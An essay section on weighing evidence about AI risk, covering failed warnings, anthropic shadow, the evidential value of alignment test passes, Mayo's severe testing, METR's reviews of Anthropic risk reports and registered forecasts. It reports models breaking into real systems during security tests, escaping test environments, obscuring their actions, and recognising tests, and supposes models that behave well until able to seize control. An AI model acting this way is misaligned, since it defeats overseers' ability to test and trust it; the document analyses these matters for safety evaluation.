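Warnings of disasters that don't happen are still some evidence against the person who gave them. Fifty separate warnings that each give a 2% chance of disaster add up to one expected disaster. If none happens, the evidence favours someone who saw no danger at all over the person who gave the warnings, by a factor of about 2.7. Warnings, like reassurances, can also be uninformative. If someone raises the alarm at every new model whatever its abilities, their next alarm gives no one a reason to worry more.

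*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, another of Alexander's essays, gives the best-known reply. A doctor warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 milligrams and then at 500, so the patient laughs at the next warning, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had claimed only that some dose would be fatal and that nobody knew which. Alexander thinks that people who mock warnings about successively larger AI models are making the patient's mistake.

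He agrees that the size of each stated risk matters. If two theories start out equally probable, and one gives a 2% chance of disaster on each of three occasions while the other gives none, three occasions without disaster lower the first theory's probability only from 50% to 48.5%. If the first theory had given a 90% chance each time, its probability would fall to about 0.1%. He also distinguishes risks that grow, such as the risk from a rising dose, from risks that stay the same. When a risk stays the same, people should gradually stop listening to someone who keeps warning of it without new information.

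The reply is convincing about the patient's fourth dose, but it depends on the assumption that some dose is fatal. That is well established for drugs, but whether AI has an equivalent is part of the dispute. The safe doses also did count against the doctor on the danger of low doses. If the doctor had given each dose a 20% chance of causing harm, the three results would favour, by a factor of about 2, someone who had thought those doses safe. They wouldn't favour either person's view of 1,000 milligrams unless the two had disagreed about how the danger at low doses related to the danger at high ones.

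#### The same standard for people who predict catastrophe

If quiet years hardly count against people who predict catastrophe, those people can't treat the same years as support either. After each new model, they can easily postpone the forecast by saying that the danger will come with the next one. No number of quiet years can refute a forecast that is always postponed, but only because the forecast never implied that any of those years was unlikely to be quiet.

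One way to check for this is to see whether the forecast declines as time passes. With a constant yearly risk, a forecaster who said 20% by 2100 in May 2023 should say about 19.2% in December 2026, because less time remains. Someone who still says 20% has slightly raised their estimate of the yearly risk. That may be reasonable given how fast AI has improved, but the increase should be based on something they have learned since 2023.

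A forecaster who expects most of the risk at a certain stage should lower their estimate more steeply once that stage has passed. Suppose that half of a 20% risk lies before 2055. If no catastrophe has occurred by then, the remaining risk should be 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. Writing that figure down today lets others notice later if the forecaster keeps postponing the danger.

### The anthropic shadow

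A more unusual objection to learning anything from the absence of catastrophes is that nobody could have observed anything else. If AI had killed everyone in 2025, nobody would be alive in 2026 to record it. People who study only centenarians will find that none of them died young, whatever they ate, and people who study human history may be making a similar mistake.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed this idea for natural disasters such as supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts. ("Anthropic" here means having to do with the existence of observers, not the AI company.) Let P be the chance of a disaster in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share that had the disaster is:

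PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is 1/11, or about 9%. Survivors who used their own history to estimate the risk would get a figure 5.5 times too low. The error is larger for deadlier disasters, and for events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". On that view, even humanity's 200,000 years of survival would be no evidence that extinction is rare.

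Thomas argues that it is a mistake to disregard humanity's survival as evidence just because humans could not have observed their own extinction. In his view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. He imagines a Martian, Jill, who watches Earth from a safe distance. She would have lived to see humanity die out, so nobody would tell her to ignore its survival. A human, Jack, knows the same facts about Earth's history, and it would be odd if he had to draw a different conclusion just because he lives there.

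The 5.5 comes from leaving out part of the evidence. Given that humanity survived, there were probably fewer disasters than usual, so the record does make the rate look too low. But survival is itself evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel. Suppose there have been 11 periods with one disaster, which people survived. The probability of that history is:

11 × P × (1 − P)^10 × Q

Q does not depend on P, so it does not affect the comparison. This history is about 72 times as likely at a rate of 1/11 as at a rate of 1/2. The record is therefore a reasonable guide, at least when it is long.

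Thomas's argument seems stronger, though he expects some philosophers to reject his assumptions about how people should reason about their own existence. The dispute barely matters for AI yet, because the years since May 2023 favour the sceptics by a factor of 1.01 if he is right and by a factor between 1 and 1.01 if Ćirković and colleagues are right. The second factor is above 1 because some of the catastrophes in the definition would leave survivors to notice them.

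### Incidents short of disaster

Smaller incidents are often much stronger evidence than the absence of a disaster, because rival theories disagree more about how likely they are. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had got into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. A few days before the July report, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August.

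Nobody seems to have asked the two groups from 2023 about incidents like these. Suppose the concerned group would have given a 60% chance of at least one by the end of 2026, and the sceptics 40%. These figures are invented, and they are close together because a sceptic about extinction can easily believe that AI models will sometimes cause damage. The ratio of 1.5 still favours the concerned group by 0.58 bits, about 40 times as much evidence as the sceptics gained from the absence of a catastrophe over the same years.

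The incidents are stronger evidence on narrower questions. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Someone who had trusted those audits would presumably have given such an incident a low probability, perhaps 10%. If a critic of the audits had given it 50%, the ratio in the critic's favour would be 5. The ratio would be smaller against someone who had noticed that Anthropic's earlier reports described milder forms of the same behaviour.

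Researchers can also repeat an incident, which they can't do with the years since 2023. In one of the four cases, the model stopped its attack when it identified the systems as real. But when Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record, it usually continued the attack. The original outcome was lucky, and without the repetitions researchers could easily have counted it as evidence of good behaviour.

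A count of incidents is useful only with the right denominator. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is less than one in 100 million, but most of those runs gave the model no opportunity to attack an outside system. The relevant rate is how often models did so in runs where they could reach such a system and had a task that might lead them to it. The count also depends on how well the search worked, and Anthropic's original search of about 141,000 records had left out the set that contained the fourth incident.

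The details of the incidents can distinguish between theories when an uneventful year would not. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing the tasks they had been given and tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. It found no sign that they were pursuing other goals or trying to hide what they had done. Suppose the chance of finding no such signs in these four cases was 60% on the theory that models secretly pursue their own goals, and 95% on the theory that they are merely reckless. The incidents would then favour recklessness over secret goals by a factor of about 1.6, even though both theories had predicted trouble.

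## Predicting good behaviour in safety tests

Alignment tests look for behaviour such as deceiving users or sabotaging work. A trustworthy model will pass them, but so will a model that secretly pursues its own goals and behaves well whenever it thinks someone is watching. A developer who predicts that its next model will pass may therefore be right whichever kind of model it has built.

### What a pass is worth

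The weight of a pass depends on the probability that the test would have caught an untrustworthy model. Call this probability d. If a trustworthy model always passes, the likelihood ratio in favour of trustworthiness is:

likelihood ratio from a pass = 1 ÷ (1 − d)

The last column of the table is for someone who was 80% sure beforehand that the model was trustworthy.

| d | Likelihood ratio | Bits | Probability after a pass |
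|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.3 | 98% |

Developers rarely know d, and this uncertainty considerably lowers the evidential value of a pass. If d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, an untrustworthy model has a 50% chance of passing, so the ratio is 2. That is much closer to the ratio for the poor test than for the good one.

More tests help only if they could catch what the earlier ones missed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an untrustworthy model has a 50% chance of being able to recognise tests of a certain kind. If it can, it passes them all; if it can't, each test has an even chance of catching it. One pass then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.33 and ten passes give 2.0, but a thousand would give hardly any more than ten. An assessor who treated the ten tests as independent would get about 18. When tests share a weakness,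 their combined ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability that an untrustworthy model passes them all because of it, however many tests there are.

### Mayo's severity requirement

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2026) bases her general account of evidence in *Severe Testing* on the same question, whether a test would have found the flaw. She holds that data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would probably have done worse on the test if it were false. She calls a test severe if it meets the second condition. She takes the term from Popper, who she thinks never worked out the idea adequately.

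For a model that passes its alignment tests, the severity of those tests is d. If d is 0.1, an untrustworthy model would have passed nine times out of ten, so the claim that the model is trustworthy has not passed a severe test. The likelihood ratio of 1.11 also shows that the pass is weak evidence for that claim.

Mayo also applies the requirement to tests that find no problem. Such a finding is good evidence that a problem is smaller than a given size only if the test would probably have revealed a problem of that size. For example, if 300 independent test conversations contain no misbehaviour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the rate of misbehaviour, and in Mayo's terms the claim that the rate is below 1% has passed a severe test. But the same result is poor evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, because at a rate of 0.1% the test would have had only a 26% chance of catching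 any misbehaviour.

#### Where the two accounts differ

Mayo objects that a likelihood ratio can strongly favour a claim that nobody has tested properly. In one of her examples, the claims are "90% of swans are white" and "all swans are black". A single white swan refutes the second claim, so the ratio in favour of the first is infinite, but that swan is almost no evidence against the figure being 30% or 60%. Similarly, a pass on an easy safety test might be thousands of times as likely from a trustworthy model as from an openly hostile one, yet be little evidence against the model behaving well only when watched. Someone who uses likelihood ratios can accept all this, as long as they state which rival claim each ratio is measured against.

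The accounts also differ over whether it matters what would have happened if the results had been different. Suppose a developer retrains a model after each failed test and stops when a version passes, with a limit of five attempts. If every version is untrustworthy and d is 0.5, the chance that one will pass is 97%. On Mayo's account, this procedure is a very weak test, because it would nearly always have led to the announcement "our model passed". Someone who knows only the announcement should reach the same conclusion from likelihoods, since the likelihood ratio for the announcement is 1/0.97, or 1.03. They would go wrong only if they used the probability that a single version passes instead of the 97%.

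Even when every result is public, there is still disagreement about whether the plan for when to stop testing matters. The likelihood ratio depends only on the results, but Mayo thinks they are weaker evidence if the plan was to keep going until they looked good. Her opponents can reply that such a plan rarely produces strong misleading evidence if both theories were fixed beforehand. The likelihood ratio in favour of a false theory averages 1 when its rival is true, so the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. This limit doesn't hold if someone invents the theory after seeing the data. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always a rival theory on which "things just had to turn out the way they actually did", and that theory has a likelihood of 1.

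Two philosophers of science and a mathematical psychologist complain that Mayo's requirement doesn't demand specific, risky hypotheses. She answers that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* makes a more technical criticism, that a rule with a fixed severity threshold doesn't converge on the truth as data accumulate. A rule that always requires 95% severity, for example, can keep giving false alarms one time in 20, however large the sample. The paper shows that raising the threshold as the sample grows solves at least part of the problem.

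Severity also isn't meant to measure how probable a claim is. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) separates the goal of finding well-tested claims from that of finding highly probable ones. Someone who gave a model only a 1% chance of being trustworthy, then saw it pass a test with a d of 0.9, should still put the chance at only 9%. That 9% matters more than the test's severity when deciding whether to release the model. But the calculation needs a value for d, and asking how severe the test was is a good way to stop people from assuming a high one.

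### Can models tell when they are being tested?

By 2025 some models could recognise safety tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify transcripts of alignment tests and often understood the tests' exact purpose. During a task that involved finding information, an older model, Claude 3 Opus, had reasoned unprompted about being tested.

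A model may also register the difference without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. The probe's best AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models studied. Given one random prompt of each kind, it would therefore rate the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to the paper, recognition seems to increase with model size. It also depends heavily on the test, since GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of OpenAI's ordinary tests but few of its replayed conversations.

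A trustworthy model could recognise every test and still behave as usual, and a successful probe shows only that the model contains information about whether it is being tested. Evaluators still take the problem seriously. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. If the evaluator had published a pass instead, readers would have had no good way to estimate d.

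A model that believes it is in a test may also behave worse, because it may attack a target it would leave alone if it believed the target was real. In the four break-ins that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, the test instructions had told the models they were in a simulation.

Recognition can let some untrustworthy models pass, which lowers d, and may make some trustworthy ones fail. If f is the probability that a trustworthy model fails, the ratio for a pass becomes (1 − f)/(1 − d). With a d of 0.5 and an f of 0.2 (both invented), the ratio for a pass is 1.6 instead of 2, and a failure favours the untrustworthy theory by a factor of 2.5 instead of ruling out the trustworthy one.

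Training can also lower d. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. She adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

#### Estimating the detection probability

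Researchers can estimate d by deliberately training misaligned models, called model organisms, and checking whether their tests catch them. If the tests catch nine of ten varied examples, that is some reason to think d is high, at least for models that resemble those examples. It is weaker evidence about misalignment that arises by accident, which may look quite different.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thinks a test of this kind on Anthropic's Mythos model confirmed that a misaligned model could get through all of the evaluations undetected. Yet he is confident that Anthropic is right about Mythos's alignment, and thinks a model would have to be quite a lot smarter for undetected misalignment to be a worry. These views are consistent because someone can trust a model for reasons other than its test results, but the tests then justify less of that trust.

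### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The report gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. Anthropic says each ground makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion has to come from combining them.

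The combined weight of these grounds depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them. If the methods it used then had the same blind spot as its current assessment, that experience adds less to the assessment. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

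METR's review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, appeared in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

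METR and Anthropic both concluded that the risk was low, but their agreement isn't an endorsement of Anthropic's alignment tests. A model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one whether or not it is trustworthy, so the absence of catastrophic harm from such a model has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the theory that it is trustworthy and the theory that it isn't. METR's doubts about the methods imply that the ratio for a clean test result isn't much higher.

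The distinction matters more as models become more capable. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned and, if it is, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, for a total risk of 0.2%. Passing a test with a d of 0.3 would lower this only to 0.15%, but the risk was already low. If the next model is equally likely to be misaligned and passes the same test, but has a 20% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned, the risk is 3%. If it had passed a test with a d of 0.9 instead, the risk would be 0.5%.

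METR's later work suggests that limited capabilities may not be reassuring for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it extensive access to private data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

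Limited capabilities also help keep d high. Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe Claude Mythos Preview could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence about it. If Anthropic was right, the tests of that model deserve some weight. If a more capable model passed the same tests, its results could justify less trust.

#### The earlier review of Opus 4.6

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, which it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have reduced. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there were other misses. Each known miss is direct evidence that d is below 1, at least for minor misbehaviour.

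METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable, since real use can reveal problems that tests miss, but it depends on people noticing incidents. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 got into a real outside system during a security test, and Anthropic, which had the best access to the records, didn't find out until August. This happened in a test and not in public use, so METR's statement was correct as far as anyone knew, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months.

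### Theories that differ only for stronger models

Better tests can't distinguish between theories that make the same predictions about every model we can test. One theory might be that models trained with current methods will remain trustworthy however capable they become. Another might be that they will remain trustworthy until one of them is able to take control from humans and keep it. If no existing model is close to that point, both theories assign the same probability to every test result and conversation so far, and to the years without a catastrophe. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1 on all present data, and a million more clean results from models like these wouldn't change the odds.

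The odds between the two theories therefore remain whatever they were before anyone looked at the data.

One reply is that those odds may be very low. For any well-tested claim, someone can construct a rival that agrees with all the tests and differs only where nobody has looked. For example, a bridge that has held every lorry so far might collapse under the first purple one. If people had to take every such rival seriously, no amount of testing could justify crossing a bridge. Gardiner interprets Mayo's severe testing in terms of relevant alternatives, where evidence has to rule out the serious possibilities but not every conceivable one.

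The reply works against the theory about the purple lorry, because nobody has a reason to think that colour matters. It is less convincing against the theory about control. A system with aims of its own would have a reason to behave well until it could achieve them, and models can already distinguish some tests from real use. People disagree about how likely such aims are, and they have to settle that with arguments about training and goals, because both theories predict a clean record.

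Physicists faced a version of this problem after the 1919 eclipse. Mayo recounts that numerous plausible theories would have saved Newton's account of gravity, and that many of them fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did. Physicists refuted each of these rivals separately rather than dismissing them as far-fetched. They could do this because each rival had another consequence they could check.

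The theories about AI may have such consequences too, in which case their ratio isn't exactly 1. Evidence from inside the models might help separate them, since a model that behaves well only when watched must somehow represent whether anyone is watching. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes detected roughly this kind of distinction in all six models. That hardly favours the second theory, because a trustworthy model could also easily learn to tell tests from ordinary requests. Evidence that a model used the distinction to decide whether to behave well would count for much more. If researchers looked for such evidence and found none, the ratio would again be 1/(1 − d), where d is now the chance that the search would have detected this use of the distinction if it existed.

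The theories may also differ about how behaviour changes as models become more capable. If untrustworthiness develops gradually, tests should have caught an earlier model that was less able to hide it. Suppose a reader thinks that, if the second theory is true, there is a 50% chance of gradual development. The reader also thinks tests would have had a 60% chance of catching an earlier model if development was gradual, and no chance if it was sudden. A clean record would then have a probability of 70% on the second theory, and would favour the first by a ratio of about 1.4. This is some evidence, but not much, and its strength depends on how likely sudden change is. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

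However, Anthropic observed that Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively obscured what they were doing. Anthropic didn't think the model had dangerous goals, and a model that cuts corners to finish its work is quite different from one waiting for a chance to take control. But anyone who argues that untrustworthy models would have shown early signs by now has to explain why these incidents aren't such signs. Their argument would be more convincing if they had said beforehand what the signs would look like.

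## Choosing predictions whose success would count

Before seeing any results, people who disagree about AI can calculate how much evidence each of several candidate questions is likely to produce. They list the rival theories, including the naive baselines, and use the probability of each outcome under each theory. They then keep the questions on which the theories differ most, and register their predictions and the scoring rule before anyone sees the answers.

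### Expected evidence

Suppose the forecaster and the critic from the benchmark example want a question about the next model, now that the last one has scored 62. If the forecaster's theory gives "yes" a probability of p and the critic's gives it q, the forecaster can expect to gain this much if the theory is right:

expected bits = p × log₂(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log₂[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)]

This is the sum of the evidence from a yes and the evidence from a no, each multiplied by its probability. Swapping p and q gives the evidence the critic can expect to gain if the critic is right. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

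| Question about the next model | Forecaster | Critic | Bits from a yes | Expected bits if the forecaster is right | Expected bits if the critic is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it score above 62? | 98% | 90% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Will it score at least 68? | 70% | 15% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Will it solve a problem that has defeated every earlier model? | 10% | 1% | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

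A yes to the question about the unsolved problem would be the most impressive hit, but neither side expects one, so they will probably learn very little from it. They should choose the question about a score of 68. If the forecaster is right, about four independent questions like that would on average move even odds to 20 to 1, compared with 58 questions like "Will it score above 62?".

Which prediction to choose depends on the rival forecaster. The last three models scored 48, 55 and 62, so the trend predicts 69 for the next one. Someone who relied on that trend might put the chance of a score of at least 68 at 65%. Against that person, the forecaster's expected evidence from the question falls from 1.1 bits to 0.008. To beat the trend, a forecaster needs a question on which the theory predicts something different.

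Researchers can register the predictions of rival hypotheses along with their own. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of networks of language models, has a table of what three hypotheses predicted for one experiment. The researchers wrote the predictions down before collecting the data, but they kept the dated file in their own project records rather than with a third party, so readers have to trust the date.

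### What a simple method already predicts

For benchmark scores, the trend is usually a harder baseline to beat than persistence. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares several methods of predicting the next period's scores from earlier ones. Persistence had about a fifth less error than the historical average on monthly forecasts and about a third less on yearly ones. But on the monthly forecasts, every method that modelled the trajectory had less error than persistence.

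A forecaster who waits until some of a new model's scores are public has an even stronger baseline to beat. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a program that estimates a model's missing benchmark scores from the few scores already known for that model and the scores of earlier models. Across 27 newly released models, it typically came within 4.83 points of the true score when it had five of the model's scores, and within 2.57 when it had ten. So someone who sees five scores and then predicts a sixth to within five points has done about as well as a program that uses no theory of why models improve.

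The rule for judging a prediction can require it to beat certain baselines. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) set such a rule for four rounds of forecasts about which brands a model would mention. The main forecast had to beat a constant, the overall rate and each brand's own history on both the Brier score and the log score, and it did so in all four rounds. But the winning forecasts were based on how often brands had appeared in several earlier answers. Their success shows that a model's answers are fairly stable, and a person could make the same forecasts without knowing why the model prefers one brand to another.

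### Asking people beforehand

If the rivals haven't published any probabilities, someone has to ask them for some before they hear the result. A researcher who already has the result can still do this by showing people several possible results without revealing which one occurred.

The answers limit how much the result can count, as the market prices did for Marcus's prediction about GPT-5.

Reporting the probability each camp gave to the predicted result is better than averaging across camps. To use invented figures, an average of 30% could come from two camps of equal size, one that said 5% and one that said 55%. The predicted result could then favour a theory by a factor of up to 20 over the first camp's view, but by at most 1.8 over the second's.

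### Searching for questions about AI risk

The 2023 forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% or 0.12% came from an attempt to find questions like this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. Over eight weeks, it brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI.

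The sceptics' median had started at 0.10% and the concerned group's at 25%, and the two groups ended only slightly closer together. Some of this convergence was due to the news, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

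Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, most of which would be settled by 2030, and collected quick forecasts on 33 of them. They judged the questions by two measures.

#### Value of information

A forecasting question's value of information is how much a person expects its answer to change their belief. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster called Eve puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%, and sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Even after such an attack, she would still put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3%, so the question's value of information about that risk is zero for her.

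Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a concerned participant who starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happened, they would lower their probability of catastrophe to 6.2%, and if it didn't, they would raise it to 29.7%. Learning whether the event happened would provide 0.04 bits of information on average. Learning whether the catastrophe would happen would provide 0.81 bits, so the question about the event is about 5% as informative. At least half the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5 to 10% as informative as learning about the catastrophe itself.

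#### Value of discrimination

The value of discrimination is how much the answer to a question is expected to change the gap between two people's estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concerned person puts a risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, a gap of 24 points. The question is whether researchers will discover some dangerous ability in an AI. The concerned person thinks there is a 60% chance that they will, and would move to 31% if it happened and 16% if it didn't. The sceptic gives the discovery a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap would then be 25.5 points after a discovery and 15.5 without one. If the true chance of a discovery is 35%, halfway between their two forecasts, the expected gap is 19 points, which is 5 points smaller than it is now.

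The expected gap shrinks only because the two people disagree about how likely the discovery is. If they agreed, neither could expect their estimate to rise or fall on average, and the expected gap would stay at 24 points unless some answer could reverse which of them had the higher estimate.

#### The best shared question

One of the strongest questions for both groups was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, so a yes would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured by a no, because it would mean years of progress without these abilities appearing. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage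 points to 21.5.

The question still seems to be open in December 2026. In the break-ins Anthropic disclosed this year, its models got into real outside systems, which is part of what the question is about. But they were carrying out assigned tasks, and breaking into a system requires much less than surviving independently. In October, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because their capabilities were limited, which suggests that it had not found the full set of abilities.

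Arithmetic partly explains the small effect. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, since a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. The answers also arrive by 2030, while the disagreement is about the whole period up to 2100. Participants could also interpret the same answer differently. If an AI resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a case that met the definition only on a technicality.

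In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities, which people argue about constantly, were weak questions for both groups of participants. A forecaster could therefore be right about benchmark scores when hardly anyone else was, and still give these participants little reason to change their minds about catastrophe. However, Rosenberg and colleagues may have missed better questions, and they didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising answers at once, which could matter more than any single one.

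### Conditional trees

Interviews with experts can produce better questions than those most popular with forecasters. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then gave the probability of each event and said how it would change their estimate of the risk.

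McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites (p = 0.025). The table shows the value of some of the best questions as a share of the maximum value any answer could provide.

| Question | Source | Share of the maximum |
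|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | Interviews | 6.3% |
| Will AI systems take away important rights from part of a country's population? | Interviews | 3.6% |
| Will research on aligning superhuman AI succeed? | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| Will a computer pass a demanding version of the Turing test? | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

The popular questions set a low standard, so a question can be many times better and still not tell forecasters much. The study's ratings also came from only eight people, who had to judge very small probabilities quickly and may not change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking whether they do when the answers start to come in around 2030.

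One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised that the experts seemed to think extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot", an early incident that reveals the danger. The incident would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could also frighten governments into acting, which would make extinction less likely. Because the probability of extinction after the incident also depends on how people respond, a test of the theory that AI is dangerous should compare how likely the incident is if the theory is true with how likely it is if the theory is false.

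### Registered predictions about later models

In 2026, several researchers registered predictions about models they had not yet tested. For each prediction, a reader can check whether a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would also have come true.

#### False effects that disappear

Scientists increasingly use language models to label data, and a dishonest scientist can keep changing the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that scientists register their prompt and settings, then use them on the next model released. They tested this with 11 set-ups on two tasks with no real effect to find: detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, and judging which of two daily food diaries had fewer calories.

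The test was registered on 25 March, when GPT-5.4 was the latest model in the sample and had produced seven false effects. Six of the seven disappeared when the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later.

If the next model simply repeated the last one's errors, as persistence assumes, all seven would have remained, so the result is strong evidence against that assumption. It is much weaker evidence against a forecast based on the base rate. In the published results from before the registration, models produced a false effect in 15% of the review cases and 24% of the diary cases. If Grok 4.20's errors were independent of GPT-5.4's, about 5.4 of the seven should have disappeared. Grok 4.20 also produced four false effects that GPT-5.4 had not.

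The low threshold probably explains why many of the false effects disappeared. A diary result counted as a false effect if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs, and a model guessing at random would do that about 31% of the time. None of GPT-5.4's six diary results reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. Many of the six may have been noise, which another model would be unlikely to repeat. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would work against a prompt that distorts the labels strongly.

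#### Eleven forecasts about emotional support

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suspect that training models to be helpful makes them too quick to give advice to people who just want someone to listen. On 25 May they registered 11 forecasts based on this theory and stated which results would count against each one. Other AI models score the behaviour out of 10. The table shows four of the forecasts.

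| Forecast | Most recent value | Would persistence come true? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 scores 6.8 to 8.2 for restraint in giving advice | 8.44 (Opus 4.7) | No |
| GPT-5.5 scores 5.5 to 7.5 for restraint | 7.53 (GPT-5.4) | No, but only just |
| Claude Opus 4.8 scores at least 9 for handling safety | 9.6 (average of leading models) | Yes |
| Agreement between individual AI judges stays between 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.47 to 0.63 | Yes |

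At least five of the 11 forecasts would come true if nothing changed. They help check that the measurements are stable, but they are almost no evidence for the theory about helpfulness. The forecasts about restraint are much riskier, and two of them already look wrong. The theory implied that DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 would show less restraint than their predecessors, but Huang and colleagues themselves report that versions of these models improved by 0.30 and 1.66 points.

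Some of the models weren't new either. By Thomas and colleagues' release dates, GPT-5.5 had been out for a month at registration, and Huang and colleagues were already using it to play the person seeking support. Claude Opus 4.8 came out two days after registration. The rule for judging its forecast also has a gap. The forecast would count as wrong if the score were above 8.5, but a score of 8.44 would already be outside the predicted range.

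Huang and colleagues deserve credit for leaving that forecast unchanged after better data removed the reason for it. They had also reported that an earlier registered hypothesis was false and promised to publish all 11 outcomes, including the misses.

#### Safe and bold predictions of one result

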